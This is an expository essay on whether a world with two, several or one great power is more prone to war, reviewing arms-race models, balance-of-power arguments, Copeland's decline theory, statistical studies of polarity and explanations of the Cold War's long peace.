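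Powers that divide their attention among several rivals can respond more slowly without destabilising the race, an advantage that the simple calculation misses. Governments need time to gather intelligence, argue about budgets and build factories. Faria and Martynyuk found that if this delay is too long, a race that would otherwise settle down can become unstable, because each side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. For the two identical countries with a reaction of 20 and a restraint of 30, their formula gives a limit of about 3.1 years, beyond which arms levels swing back and forth more and more widely. If five such powers split their reactions evenly, the same method gives a limit of about 4.5 years, because no country reacts so strongly to any single rival. The longer limit only helps if k was smaller than a to begin with.

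### How well the equations fit real arms races

Richardson tested his two-country model on military spending from 1908 to 1914 and took the rapid growth in spending as support. But there were many great powers in those years, so he had to group them into two alliances to use the model. If that grouping was right, having several powers did not prevent a two-sided arms race once they had chosen sides.

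Richardson also tried a version with ten countries. *Back to the Future* (Ward, 2020) describes how he estimated the reactions for 1935 himself, largely from British radio and the *Glasgow Herald*. He apologised to everyone concerned and admitted that the exercise was partly art. He set well over half of the possible reactions to zero, meaning that one country did not react to the other's spending. When Ward ran the equations forward on a computer decades later, simulated spending in France, Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union exploded.

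This is evidence against Deutsch and Singer's view, since that world had many powers and many pairs that ignored each other. But the evidence is weak, because Richardson chose the numbers in September 1938, when it was already easy to see where Europe was heading, and Ward thinks he underestimated how much high spending discourages further increases.

The evidence for Richardson's model in general is limited. Smith reports that most reviews have found few cases in which a stable set of equations describes how two countries' military spending interacts. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Two countries' spending can also rise together because both are reacting to a third, or because arms makers and armed forces in each country push for more money. If the pressure is domestic, the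 number of foreign rivals makes little difference to spending.

### Balancing with three or more

A different argument for several great powers is that they can protect one another. The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner argued in 1986 that even three are enough. Motin's *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* summarises his reasoning. Suppose three great powers, A, B and C, are about equally strong. If A conquers B, it will have twice the strength of C, and C will have nobody left to help it. C therefore has to come to B's aid at once. A can foresee this and has no reason to attack, so no great power disappears.

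Niou, Ordeshook and Rose added in 1989 that two great powers lack this protection. If one of them weakens, no third power can correct the imbalance, so the weaker one is unlikely to last. Both arguments are about durability and the survival of the great powers. They imply peace only if potential attackers expect the balancing to work.

The claim about two powers goes too far if it means that the weaker one will soon fall. The Soviet Union kept up for decades by building up its own forces, but this was expensive, and a state with a possible ally would not have had to rely so heavily on its own buildup.

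Wagner's argument also depends on the three powers being roughly equal. Randall Schweller, another political scientist, considered three unequal powers. A might have nine units of power, B six and C three. If two of them defeat the third, they divide its power roughly in proportion to their own.

| Alliance | A afterwards | B afterwards | C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B defeat C | 11 | 7 | 0 |
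| A and C defeat B | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| B and C defeat A | 0 | 12 | 6 |

B does much better by allying with C than with A, ending up with 12 units instead of 7. C also does slightly better with B, ending up with 6 instead of 5. So the two weaker powers should join forces against the strongest. This is still balancing, but it can go beyond defence, since B can double its power by helping to destroy A. That would leave a two-power system.

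C is in the most difficult position. If it helps to destroy A, its power doubles, but it then faces a neighbour twice as strong as itself, with no third power to turn to. It would probably be safer keeping its three units while A and B still had to worry about each other. C therefore has good reason to help B contain A, but not to help B destroy A. However, C may not be able to stop halfway, because B and C together have exactly as much power as A, and a war between equal sides is hard to control.

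Schweller thought that three was a bad number of great powers, even if they were equally strong, because two can gang up on the third. All three have to stay as alert as two superpowers would, but without the wide choice of partners that a larger system offers. In *The “Long Peace”*, Saperstein (1991) used a mathematical model of international competition to examine whether bipolar systems are safer. According to Motin, he also found three powers more violent than two. Motin reached the same conclusion from ancient cases.

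Wagner and Schweller differ mainly over what the third state will do. Wagner assumes it sees the danger and helps the victim, while Schweller allows it to join the attack and take a share. In Gallop's bargaining model, too, a third state can prevent a war or cause one, depending on whether the others expect it to join in. With more great powers, a single state's choice is less likely to decide the outcome, but buck-passing is more tempting.

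### Attention and miscalculation

Waltz accepted that governments in a multipolar world have to divide their attention, but he replied, as Wayman summarises it, that this leads to miscalculation, which makes war more likely. A government with seven possible enemies knows less about each than a government with one. It may overlook a rival's preparations, or fail to notice that a threat it made last year is no longer believable.

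So the same inattention that keeps a government from overreacting may keep it from reacting in time. Which effect matters more depends on how wars usually begin. Deutsch and Singer have the better argument if wars grow out of rivalries in which both sides watch each other obsessively and answer every move, and Waltz does if they begin because an aggressor thinks nobody will stop it. Both causes were present before the war in 1914, when two alliances were in an arms race and Germany was unsure who would oppose it, while the late 1930s fit Waltz's argument better.

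Richard Rosecrance, also a political scientist, concluded in 1966 that each system had its own drawbacks. In Haas's summary of his argument, a world with two powers has the frequent crises Waltz described, and no region is unimportant, as Waltz also said, but both sides are strongly driven to expand, even at the risk of war. With several powers, governments are less preoccupied with any one rival and run fewer arms races. There are more conflicts, but fewer that concern everyone, and it is harder to predict how they will end or how they will affect the balance of power.

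Rosecrance also thought that two powers could never relax their rivalry. But the United States and the Soviet Union soon did, signing major arms-control agreements in 1972 while they were still the only two superpowers.

He recommended a mixture he called "bi-multipolar", which would combine the best features of both systems. It would presumably need two powers strong enough to restrain everyone else, and enough independent states to mediate between them. The closest Cold War example was probably Europe in the early 1970s. But the more independent the other states become, the less the two strongest can restrain them, and a superpower that fears losing its allies may tighten its control over them.

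## The case that the number of powers is not what matters most

Europe had the same great powers in 1904 as in 1914, so their number cannot explain why a general war began in 1914 and not in 1904. Waltz accepted this limit. His theory deals with what recurs while a system lasts, and he left changes in behaviour to theories about what goes on inside states. Other scholars think this leaves out too much and look instead at whether a great power is rising or falling, where the armies stood in 1945, how democracies treat each other, or how far the strongest state is ahead of the rest.

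"Stability" in this section means peace between great powers. The part on American dominance also covers durability and wars against weaker states.

### Fear of decline

In 1996 the political scientist Dale Copeland proposed that great powers start major wars mainly because they fear becoming weaker. In a book in the *Cornell Studies in Security Affairs* series, he calls this "dynamic differentials theory" because it combines the power gap between states with how that gap is changing.

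He assumes that governments are rational and want security, but cannot know what other governments will want in the future. Suppose a strong state expects a rival to overtake it. The rival may be friendly now, but in twenty years it could be hostile and stronger. The declining state can wait and hope the rival stays friendly, or it can start a preventive war while it still has a good chance of winning. The rising state should put off any war until it has stopped rising, because every year of peace improves its chances.

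Copeland uses this last point against A. F. K. Organski and Robert Gilpin, who argued that a rising challenger attacks the leading state to gain status and rewards. All three expect trouble when the leader's advantage is shrinking, but they disagree about who will start the war. Copeland finds that Germany's leaders held back in both world wars until they thought Germany was declining, and that a declining power brought on each of the seven major pre-1900 wars he examined.

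A state can have the best army and still expect to decline. Copeland therefore separates military power from economic power and from potential power, meaning the people, land and resources a state could later turn into strength. Before 1914 Germany had a superb army, but Russia had far more people and land and was industrialising quickly. The risk of war is highest when leaders believe their decline will be deep and inevitable, because leaders who think they can recover have a good reason to wait.

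### Why two powers could be more dangerous

The number of great powers does matter in Copeland's theory, because it determines how strong a declining state must be before an attack makes sense. With several great powers, the attacker needs clear military superiority, since others may side with its victim. With two, it has only one great power to defeat, so it can attack when it is roughly equal to its rival, and sometimes even when it is weaker.

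A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a state cares only about surviving. If it attacks now, its chance of survival is its chance of winning. If it waits, its survival is at risk only if war comes later, when it will be weaker.

| Declining state's position | Survives a war now | Survives a later war | Should attack if a later war is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One equal rival | 50% | 20% | 63% |
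| One equal rival, steeper decline | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| One stronger rival | 40% | 20% | 75% |
| Three equal rivals that unite | 25% | 20% | 94% |
| Three rivals that together only match it | 50% | 20% | 63% |

With three equal rivals, the state would have to be almost certain that war was coming. If it is as strong as all three combined, its position is the same as it would be against a single equal. Germany was close to that position. Copeland cites estimates by Jacek Kugler and William Domke that Germany was almost as powerful as Britain, France and Russia combined in 1914, and almost twice as strong as Britain and France in 1939–40.

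The percentages in the last column are high, so even with two powers, a declining state is often better off waiting. If any war would destroy both sides, as a large nuclear war might, the declining state gains nothing by fighting early.

Copeland reverses Waltz's argument. Waltz valued the superpowers' independence from other states, while Niou, Ordeshook and Rose thought two-power systems would not last because they lack a third power. Copeland argues that this lack can also make them prone to war, because a declining superpower has no other great power to turn to, and none to fear if it attacks.

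Under Copeland's theory, two-power systems should be fairly safe while the balance is steady, and much less safe once one side expects a steep and lasting decline. He points out that the wars between Athens and Sparta, Rome and Carthage, and France and the Habsburgs all began when the two sides were about equal. A declining state may also take risks short of war. Its leaders weigh the danger of decline against the danger that a hard line will set off a war by accident. Copeland thinks that the side that foresaw its own decline started each of the main crises of the early Cold War.

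The Soviet Union of the 1980s is a difficult case for him. It was the weaker of two superpowers and falling further behind, yet it gave up Eastern Europe and then broke apart without attacking the United States. Nuclear weapons may explain this, or Soviet leaders may have hoped that reform would reverse the decline. Either explanation can fit the theory, but both make it harder to predict from decline alone whether a state will fight.

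Studying only cases that ended in war also makes it hard to judge how dangerous the fear of decline is. Governments often worry about the future, so historians will usually find such worries in the records of a government that started a war. One would also have to count the governments that feared decline and kept the peace.

### What was special about the Cold War

Copeland accepts the distinction between bipolar and multipolar systems, but Wagner (1993), in *What was bipolarity?*, argued that nobody had ever clearly defined it. Wagner also argued that some common definitions of bipolarity implied behaviour that did not match what states did during the Cold War.

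In his view, the years after 1945 were unusual because of the position of one state, not because there were two very strong ones. The Soviet Union came close to dominating the Eurasian continent in peacetime. Earlier states, such as Napoleon's France, had reached such a position only after a series of military victories, so their opponents had usually organised against them during a war. After 1945 the Soviet Union's opponents had to organise in peacetime, with no obvious date at which they could stop. This would help explain why the United States kept a large army in Europe for decades and worked so hard to hold NATO together, which would be somewhat surprising if superpowers did not much need allies.

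Wagner and Waltz would probably disagree about what would have happened if Soviet troops had gone home in 1945. Waltz would still have expected a cold war, because the same two states would have been far more powerful than the rest. On Wagner's account, there would have been much less reason for one. The answer affects how much we can learn from the Cold War about other pairs of great powers. If Wagner is right, two superpowers might behave quite differently when neither is close to dominating Eurasia.

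Lebow made a related criticism in *The long peace, the end of the cold war* (1994). He argued that realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and anarchy, had given weak explanations of both the Cold War's peace and its end. Part of the problem is how realists decide which states are poles. In 1979 Waltz listed population, territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence as criteria, but he gave no formula for combining them.

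The Cold War had already begun in the late 1940s, when the world looked closer to unipolar than bipolar in wealth and weapons technology. The Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a nuclear weapon until 1949. Lebow drew on United Nations statistics from 1948 and on work by Matthew Evangelista, who had argued that Western governments overrated Stalin's postwar army. Monteiro disagrees with this reading because he thinks Soviet superiority in conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass balanced American power.

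Both views are reasonable, which makes the theory harder to test. If analysts call the Soviet Union a pole because it behaved like America's rival, they can't also use bipolarity to explain the rivalry.

Lebow's more ambitious objection was that states can escape the mutual fear that neorealists expect anarchy to produce. His evidence was a group of 26 countries, including the United States, Germany, Japan and Mexico, that he thought had formed a "pluralist security community", meaning a group of independent states that expect to settle their disputes without war. The idea came from a 1957 book by Deutsch and several colleagues. If Lebow is right, five great powers inside such a community could be safer than two outside it.

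Waltz answered arguments of this kind in 2000. He accepted that democracies rarely fight each other but doubted that democracy was the reason. Britain and France nearly went to war in 1898 over Fashoda, in Sudan, and he thought they held back because both were worried about Germany. He noted that some American scholars regarded imperial Germany as a model democratic state until war broke out in August 1914. He argued that no government can be sure a friendly country will stay friendly.

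Fashoda is a strange example for Waltz, though. If he is right about it, a third great power kept two others from fighting, as supporters of multipolarity say should happen.

### One power far ahead

Most scholars in the 1990s expected American dominance to be short and end in renewed rivalry. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a unipolar world would be durable and peaceful because the American lead was so large. In his account, a state far ahead in every kind of power does not invite the challenges that a slightly stronger state does.

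Wohlforth thought American dominance removed two old causes of war. No state could hope to take over leadership of the system, so none would fight for it. The next-strongest states would also compete less with each other, because the United States could maintain the alliances and institutions that settled their local quarrels. If it took a side in a dispute, everyone would know that side would win. He thought the main danger was that the United States would lose interest and withdraw. He acknowledged that the argument was weaker for regional powers and for small countries without close ties to Washington.

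Waltz replied that unipolarity was the least durable arrangement. A dominant state takes on too many tasks abroad and wears itself out. Even if it behaves with restraint, weaker states will worry about what it may do later, so they build up their own strength or look for allies. He expected a new balance to form but said he could not use theory to predict when, which makes his prediction hard to refute. Wohlforth made the bolder prediction that no state would match the United States in any of the main elements of power for many decades.

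Waltz also worried about how a country behaves when nothing threatens it. The Soviet threat had kept American policy fairly constant, and he expected policy to become capricious without it. His example was Bosnia, where the United States did little about a genocidal war until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in the coming presidential election.

Monteiro worked out how this could lead to war. In a world with two or more great powers, a weak state threatened by one of them can look to another for protection. That can turn a small quarrel into a confrontation between great powers, but it also gives the weak state some cover. With only one great power, no such protector exists, so most weak states will give way to the dominant power. A few will not, usually because they have a bad relationship with one of its regional allies or find their present situation intolerable. These states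 have to defend themselves alone, and the best defence is a nuclear weapon. The dominant power wants to stop them before they get one, so it has a motive for preventive war even if it only wants to keep things as they are.

Iraq fits this account quite well. After it lost the Gulf War in 1991, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore", and said that with Soviet backing none of it would have happened. The United States invaded again in 2003, partly because it believed that Iraq would soon have nuclear weapons. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told the Americans that North Korea already had nuclear weapons.

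Other cases are less convincing. Monteiro expects regional wars to become more likely while the dominant power is busy elsewhere, and India and Pakistan did fight at Kargil, in Kashmir, during the 1999 Kosovo war. But he also reports that Pakistan had begun planning such an operation years earlier.

Monteiro and Wohlforth partly agree about withdrawal. Monteiro thinks a dominant power could stay out of wars by leaving other regions completely, but that regional powers would then be freer to fight each other.

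Monteiro also counted wars between states since 1816. The table below shows his figures, except for the last row, which is the length of each period divided by its number of wars.

| | 1816–1945, several powers | 1946–1989, two powers | 1990–2011, one power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Average time between those wars | About 4 years | About 15 years | 5 to 6 years |

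The 59 percent figure partly reflects the counting method, so it is weaker evidence against Wohlforth than it looks. A great-power year is one calendar year for one great power. If only one of six great powers is at war, a sixth of that year's total counts as war, but if the only great power is at war, the whole year does. Per calendar year, wars involving a great power began somewhat less often after 1990 than before 1945, though much more often than during the Cold War. The last column also covers only one country over 22 years, so the figures cannot separate the effects of unipolarity from the choices of a few American presidents.

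Wohlforth is right about wars between great powers, which killed the most people in the twentieth century, but his argument applies much less to a country like Iraq. It also explains little about what happens when the leading power's advantage shrinks, when Copeland would expect the most danger.

### The questions of fact

Some of this dispute is about definitions, but much of it depends on questions that evidence can help to answer:

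- Have great powers fought each other less often when there were two of them? Does the answer change if researchers count alliances instead of capabilities?
- Did the Cold War stay cold because there were two superpowers, because both had nuclear weapons, or because of the particular way Europe was divided in 1945?
- Do major wars usually start from miscalculation, from rivals' fixation on each other, or from fear of decline?
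- When one great power attacks another, do the rest usually help the victim, stand aside, or join the attack?
- What have the weaker or declining members of two-power rivalries done? Have they usually attacked, made peace, or collapsed?
- Are weak states more likely to keep their independence with one great power, with two, or with several?

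## What the statistics on polarity and war show

Statistical studies have not settled whether great powers fight less often when there are two of them than when there are several. Some found that they do, some found the opposite, and at least one found no difference. Researchers count great powers and alliances in different ways, and they have very few great-power wars to study.

"Stability" in this section means peace between great powers, but many of the studies use broader measures. Some count every war involving a great power, including those against weak states, and others count all wars between states.

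### How few wars there are

In *War and Peace*, Levy (2017) reports about one great-power war a decade over the past five centuries. These wars have become rarer and deadlier. Levy counts only three in the twentieth century and arguably none since 1945.

Most of the data start in 1815 or 1816, which leaves even fewer cases to study. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman (1988), in *Empirical Support for Systemic and Dyadic Explanations of International Conflict*, had complete data for 140 years, and major-power wars began in only six of them. They could not run one of their statistical models on those wars because it had more explanatory variables than there were cases.

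Wars also vary enormously in size. Richardson, the physicist who devised the arms-race equations, argued that the wars of 1820 to 1945 followed a power law, meaning that the probability of a war killing x people is proportional to x^(−a), where a is greater than 1 (Clauset 2020). If a were 1.5, wars at least a hundred times as deadly would be only ten times as rare. A few giant wars would account for most of the deaths, so the results of any study that measures the total amount of war depend heavily on what the world looked like just before 1914 and 1939.

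By Waltz's definition, the Cold War is the only two-power period since Napoleon. Researchers can make the sample look larger by treating each year as a separate observation, which gives forty-odd observations for the Cold War. But each added year provides little new information. For example, the great powers were the same in 1955 and 1956, and their alliances were nearly the same.

### Measuring inequality instead of counting powers

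One way around this problem is to measure how unequal the major powers are, which changes more often than their number. In 1972 J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey built such an index from the Correlates of War data, a collection of figures on wars, alliances and national capabilities. The index is 0 if all the major powers are equally strong and 1 if one of them has all the capabilities.

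They found that concentrated power was associated with more war in the nineteenth century and less war in the twentieth. Neither result is much evidence about two-power systems, because a world with two leading powers can have the same concentration score as a world with one. The examples below use invented shares for five powers.

| Shares of capability (%) | Concentration index | Share held by the top two |
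|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 40% |
| 40, 40, 7, 7, 6 | 0.41 | 80% |
| 53, 12, 12, 12, 11 | 0.41 | 65% |

The relationship between the concentration of power and war may not be linear either. In *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, Mansfield (1992) found an inverted U, with wars most frequent at moderate concentration and rarer when power was spread very evenly or very unevenly. A researcher who assumes a linear relationship could miss this pattern or find opposite results in different periods. Mansfield also found that the effect of the number of major powers depends on how unequal they are. If so, there may be no general answer to whether five powers are more dangerous than four.

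A simple count of poles leaves out these inequalities. It also leaves out major powers that are not poles, as Mansfield (1993) pointed out in *Concentration, Polarity, and the Distribution of Power*. A count of Cold War poles excludes Britain, France and China, although all three had large armed forces and eventually nuclear weapons.

The most recent large study, which Travlos (2020) describes in *Publication Summary*, combines several of these measures. Travlos and Daniel Geller studied all wars between states from 1816 to 2007, with one observation for each of the 192 years. Taken alone, a larger number of major powers was associated with more frequent wars but had no clear link to how deadly or long they were. Once the researchers included their other measures, a larger number of major powers was associated with less deadly wars. Wars were fewer and less deadly when capability was more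 concentrated, and when the major powers coordinated through shared institutions and inclusive alliances.

The number of major powers in the study never falls below four. The Correlates of War list counts five in 1965: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The study can therefore help show whether eight powers are worse than five, but not whether two would be better than five.

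### Wayman's test of both kinds of bipolarity

Wayman used the Correlates of War data to test capability and alliances separately. He circulated his theory among colleagues before analysing any data, so he could not fit his hypotheses to the results. He took readings every five years from 1815 to 1965, but moved three of them to 1913, 1938 and 1946 to limit distortion from the world wars. He then added up the nation-months major powers spent at war in the five years after each reading, with two countries at war for a year counting as 24.

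He classed power as bipolar if the two strongest states held more than half of all the major powers' capability. For alliances, he defined a bloc as a group of major powers that all had defence pacts with one another, and counted each bloc or unattached power as one pole. He then divided the number of poles by the number of major powers, so a lower score means the powers are more tightly grouped into blocs. If three of five powers form a bloc and the other two stand alone, there are three poles and the score is 0.6.

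The two kinds of bipolarity were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing argued in 1977 that two dominant powers tend to gather the lesser ones around them. Wayman's figures show no such tendency over the whole period, though he thought it might appear when two powers were extremely far ahead of the rest, as they were in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

Power was multipolar in 34 percent of the years, and 27 percent of the wars began in those years. Wars were therefore slightly less common under power multipolarity, but the difference could be due to chance. The wars differed much more in size. Three-quarters of the wars that began under power multipolarity were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those under power bipolarity were small. This fits Waltz's view that great powers can be dragged into their allies' wars when they depend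 on those allies.

Wayman's 50 percent rule is the weak point. With four equal powers, the top two would hold exactly 50 percent of capability, so a slight lead would make the system "bipolar". Under this rule, about two-thirds of the 150 years were power bipolar, and at least three-quarters of those bipolar years came before 1945, when most scholars see several great powers. The result also became weaker when Wayman tried other cut-offs. It is some evidence that wars stay smaller when the top two powers hold a large share of capability, but it is a weak test of a world with only two great powers.

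### Do alliances cause wars or anticipate them?

Wayman found that in the twentieth century, the amount of war tended to fall when the powers moved away from two camps. The correlation between the two changes was −0.56, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. It accounts for about 31 percent of the variation in war and is based on only about a dozen observations.

In the nineteenth century, an increase in the number of independent poles had a correlation of 0.31 with the amount of war that followed, compared with −0.48 in the twentieth century. Blocs tended to break up before nineteenth-century wars and tighten before twentieth-century ones. Wayman suggested that nineteenth-century governments may have left their blocs when war seemed likely so that they could choose from more possible partners, but he had no measure of hostility to test this with.

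His explanation raises a problem for all research on alliances and war, because governments choose allies partly based on the wars they expect. If two camps tighten and then fight, the alliances may have caused the war, or both sides may have seen it coming and prepared. Wars also change alliances, and Wayman found that blocs tended to loosen after a war in both centuries. To separate cause from effect, a researcher would need a measure of something that changed alliances without otherwise affecting the risk of war, and Wayman had none.

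The two main periods of tight alliances in his data were the Cold War and the years just before the First World War. Only the earlier period ended in a general war, so tight alliances cannot be enough to cause one.

If both of Wayman's twentieth-century results are right, Waltz was right about capability and Deutsch and Singer were right about alliances. The safest arrangement would then be two dominant powers with loose camps, much like Europe in the early 1970s. But the results only partly reconcile the two views, because Waltz expected two powers to have fewer major wars with each other, whereas Wayman found smaller wars, in a count that also includes wars against weak states. Wayman also did not test whether divided attention calms governments or causes them to miscalculate.

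### Why another count of poles gave the opposite result

In 1975 Bueno de Mesquita found that having more poles was associated with more war in the twentieth century. He grouped states into clusters by their alliances and counted the possible pairs of clusters. The number of pairs had a correlation of 0.32 with the amount of war over the next five years, and an increase in the number of pairs had a correlation of 0.52.

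Wayman traced much of his disagreement with Bueno de Mesquita to which states each of them included. Bueno de Mesquita counted clusters among all states, so his total could rise as more countries became independent. One of his clusters for 1960 was Finland and Mongolia. Because there were ten other clusters, adding this one raised the number of pairs of clusters from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have. By his measure, the 1950s were among the four most multipolar decades, while by Wayman's they were the most bipolar since the Napoleonic Wars.

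Wayman's choice makes more sense for studying great-power war, since Finland and Mongolia are unlikely to have influenced it as much as NATO did. Wayman also compared his index with eight published measures of alliance polarity and found that some pairs of measures moved in opposite directions. Two scholars could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same wars by choosing different measures.

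Bueno de Mesquita returned to the question with Lalman in 1988, studying European crises from 1816 to 1965. They found no sign that the distribution of power, the number of poles or the tightness of the poles affected the risk of war. A model based on the incentives of individual decision-makers did better. But they acknowledged that their measure of polarity was closer to Deutsch and Singer's idea than to Waltz's. Their finding about the number of poles is therefore stronger evidence against Deutsch and Singer than against Waltz.

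To get more cases, Michael Haas compared regional systems in Europe, Asia and Hawaii in *International Subsystems*, using lists of wars compiled by Richardson and by Quincy Wright. He concluded that bipolar systems have fewer but longer wars, which is nearly the reverse of Wayman's result. Wayman suspected that Haas had sorted whole eras into types by impression, without making clear whether he was judging by capability or alliances. Such judgements matter in the Hawaiian case, where Haas counted three great powers in the mid-eighteenth century and Motin counts four.

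### Two and three powers in earlier centuries

Older history offers more two-power systems, but the records are less reliable. Ted Hopf studied Europe from 1495 to 1559, when by his account the system changed from multipolar to bipolar. Europe remained about as unstable as before, although Waltz's theory implies that it should have become clearly more peaceful. Hopf attributed this to the balance between attack and defence and to what leaders believed about that balance. Manus Midlarsky replied in *Polarity and International Stability* that the effect of polarity depends on how scarce the things states want are, so the same change could matter much more in one period than in another.

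Motin's *Polarity and War* (2020) drew on six two-power systems covering 1,015 years. He counted "central wars", which are intense wars that involve most of the great powers and may threaten the survival of at least one. They broke out about every 35 years in the two-power systems and every 39 years in multipolar Europe between 1556 and 1945. He concluded that bipolar systems are less stable, but with only ten wars in the multipolar group, a four-year difference means very little. When he later used a larger set of cases, the bipolar average fell to 31 years and the multipolar average rose to 85.

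In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, he added three ancient systems with three great powers each.

| System | Great powers | Central wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean, 281–202 BC | Egypt, Seleucid Empire, Macedon | 4 | 20 years |
| China, AD 214–264 | Wei, Wu, Shu | 3 | 17 years |
| China, AD 535–577 | Eastern Wei, Liang, Western Wei, and their successors | 2 | 22 years |

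Together they had nine central wars in 174 years, or one every 19 years. If such wars happened at random, averaging one every 39 years, a period that long would have nine or more about one time in 26. If the count is right, that is fairly strong evidence that three-power systems are dangerous. But Motin notes that fighting in the second system was so constant that it could count as a single war, which would reduce the total to seven. Chance alone would produce seven or more about one time in six.

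The third and weakest state started none of the nine wars, while the second-strongest started seven and the strongest started two. Motin argues that the second-strongest state starts wars because it can hope to replace the leader and expects the weakest not to help the leader become even stronger.

Third powers sometimes helped a victim, as Wagner expected, but they also tried to take land for themselves. When Wei invaded Shu in 263, Wu attacked elsewhere to draw off Wei's troops. But once Shu was clearly losing, Wu rushed to seize Shu's eastern lands before Wei could. When rebellion weakened Egypt, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire secretly agreed to divide its territory. Motin found four cases in which two powers tried to take land from the third when it seemed close to collapse.

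He chose these systems because they differed in geography, culture and military technology but had the same number of great powers. But each also grew out of a broken empire, and rulers in all three wanted to rebuild one. That ambition could cause frequent wars for survival whether a system had two states or five.

The last Chinese system allows a rough check of Motin's view that three great powers are more dangerous than two, because its three powers emerged after a long stalemate between a northern state and a series of southern dynasties. When the northern state split in two, the rulers still wanted to reunify China, but there were now three great powers instead of two. Within 45 years, two central wars had broken out and one of the three states had disappeared. This fits Motin's view, though the collapse of the northern state could also have caused some of the fighting.

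## What kept the Cold War from becoming a war

The United States and the Soviet Union were armed rivals for more than forty years and never fought a major war against each other. In the 1980s the historian John Lewis Gaddis called this "the long peace". Those who argue that bipolarity is stable treat it as their best evidence, but it has at least three other possible explanations: nuclear weapons, both countries' satisfaction with what they had won by 1945, and luck.

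Gaddis thought that a two-power system was simple enough for ordinary leaders to manage, and that nuclear weapons made those leaders careful. He added that the two countries traded so little that they had few economic quarrels, and that spy satellites made a surprise attack harder to prepare. He also thought they had come to follow unwritten rules, such as leaving each other's spheres of influence alone (regions where one great power limits other states' choices and its rivals mostly accept this). Hoffmann, writing in 1987, also thought that agreed rules kept the rivalry within limits.

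"Stability" in this section means peace between great powers, except in the part on protected states, which is about the survival of states.

### How unusual the long peace was

Levy estimated from five centuries of history that the chance of 44 years without a great-power war was about 0.5 percent. Siverson and Ward objected in *The Long Peace* (2002) that this figure covers all the great powers, while most writers on the long peace mean only the United States and Russia. Those two countries had never fought a war since the United States was founded, however many great powers there were at the time.

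They then counted the years that each pair of major powers had spent at peace since 1816. Of 2,660 such years, 881, or about a third, began a "long peace" of at least 42 unbroken years, their figure for the length of the Cold War. This makes the Cold War look less exceptional, but seven very long stretches supply about half of the 881, so the sample is smaller than it seems.

Whether the Korean War broke the long peace depends on which countries count. The Correlates of War project counts China as a major power from 1950, and China fought the United States, Britain and France in Korea. If only the superpowers count, the peace mostly held, but Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones over North Korea, and nearly 300 Soviet servicemen died. The Soviet and American governments both kept quiet about it, since publicity could have brought demands for a wider war.

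### The years before the Soviet bomb

Waltz answered the nuclear explanation by arguing that bipolarity came first. The two countries would have been far stronger than everyone else even without nuclear weapons, and they were already at peace when only one of them had the bomb. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Smirnov and Zubok write in *Nuclear Weapons after Stalin's Death* that the Soviet army was still months away from receiving atomic weapons when Stalin died in March 1953. Fear of mutual destruction therefore can't explain the peace of the late 1940s.

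America's arsenal was small at first. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists 2 weapons in 1945, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 299 in 1950. No weapon was fully assembled in early 1947, and according to Jacob Battle the air force had only 22 bombers that year able to carry one.

Still, the years from 1945 to 1950 are weak evidence for Waltz. If great-power wars come about once a decade, as Levy found, about 60 percent of five-year periods will pass without one. The Soviet Union had just lost some 27 million people and was in no condition to start another world war. Nuclear weapons also already existed, and Stalin had seen what two of them did to Japan.

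The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, even though it knew the monopoly would end. It did not know when, and *Newly Declassified Documents Trace Beginnings of Superpower Nuclear Arms Race* (2019) shows that American intelligence found the Soviet project hard to follow. Copeland thinks this kind of expected decline leads to preventive war, and some Americans did argue for one. General Omar Bradley was among those who called the idea folly, because the Soviet army could respond by invading Western Europe and starting another long, bloody struggle. Fear of conventional war therefore accounts for some of the restraint that people later credited to nuclear weapons.

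Waltz later wrote that the probability of major war among nuclear-armed states "approaches zero", a line quoted in *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest. If he is right, the number of great powers matters much less once all of them have nuclear weapons.

### Whether the bomb was necessary

Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the superpowers would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons. Few people who had lived through the Second World War could imagine repeating it. The only two countries able to start another world war had both won the last one, and each was comfortably dominant in its own sphere. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over open conquest. Both governments believed that a small war could easily grow into an intolerable one.

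Mueller doubted that the Soviet Union would have attacked Western Europe even if its army could have overrun the region. The Soviets had no way to stop the United States from mobilising across the ocean and fighting its way back, as it had after 1941. Stalin knew how much the United States could produce, because it had sent him 409,526 trucks and more than half a pound of food per Soviet soldier for every day of the war.

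In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), a reply published alongside Mueller's article, Jervis argued that conventional weapons leave at least one side some hope of gaining from a war. The Second World War destroyed the governments that started it, but the Soviet Union came out of it with far more influence. An attacker may also expect to win quickly, as Germany did in 1940. If the war goes badly, the two sides usually have months or years to negotiate before the damage becomes unbearable. A nuclear war could destroy both countries within hours, and neither could be sure of stopping it once it had begun.

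Jervis agreed that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied, but he pointed out that satisfied countries have fought each other. Each may arm only to protect what it has and still frighten the other. Deterrence may also have produced some of that satisfaction. The two sides argued over Germany for years after 1945, and European governments did not formally accept the continent's postwar borders until the Helsinki agreement of 1975, when trying to move them by force could have been suicidal.

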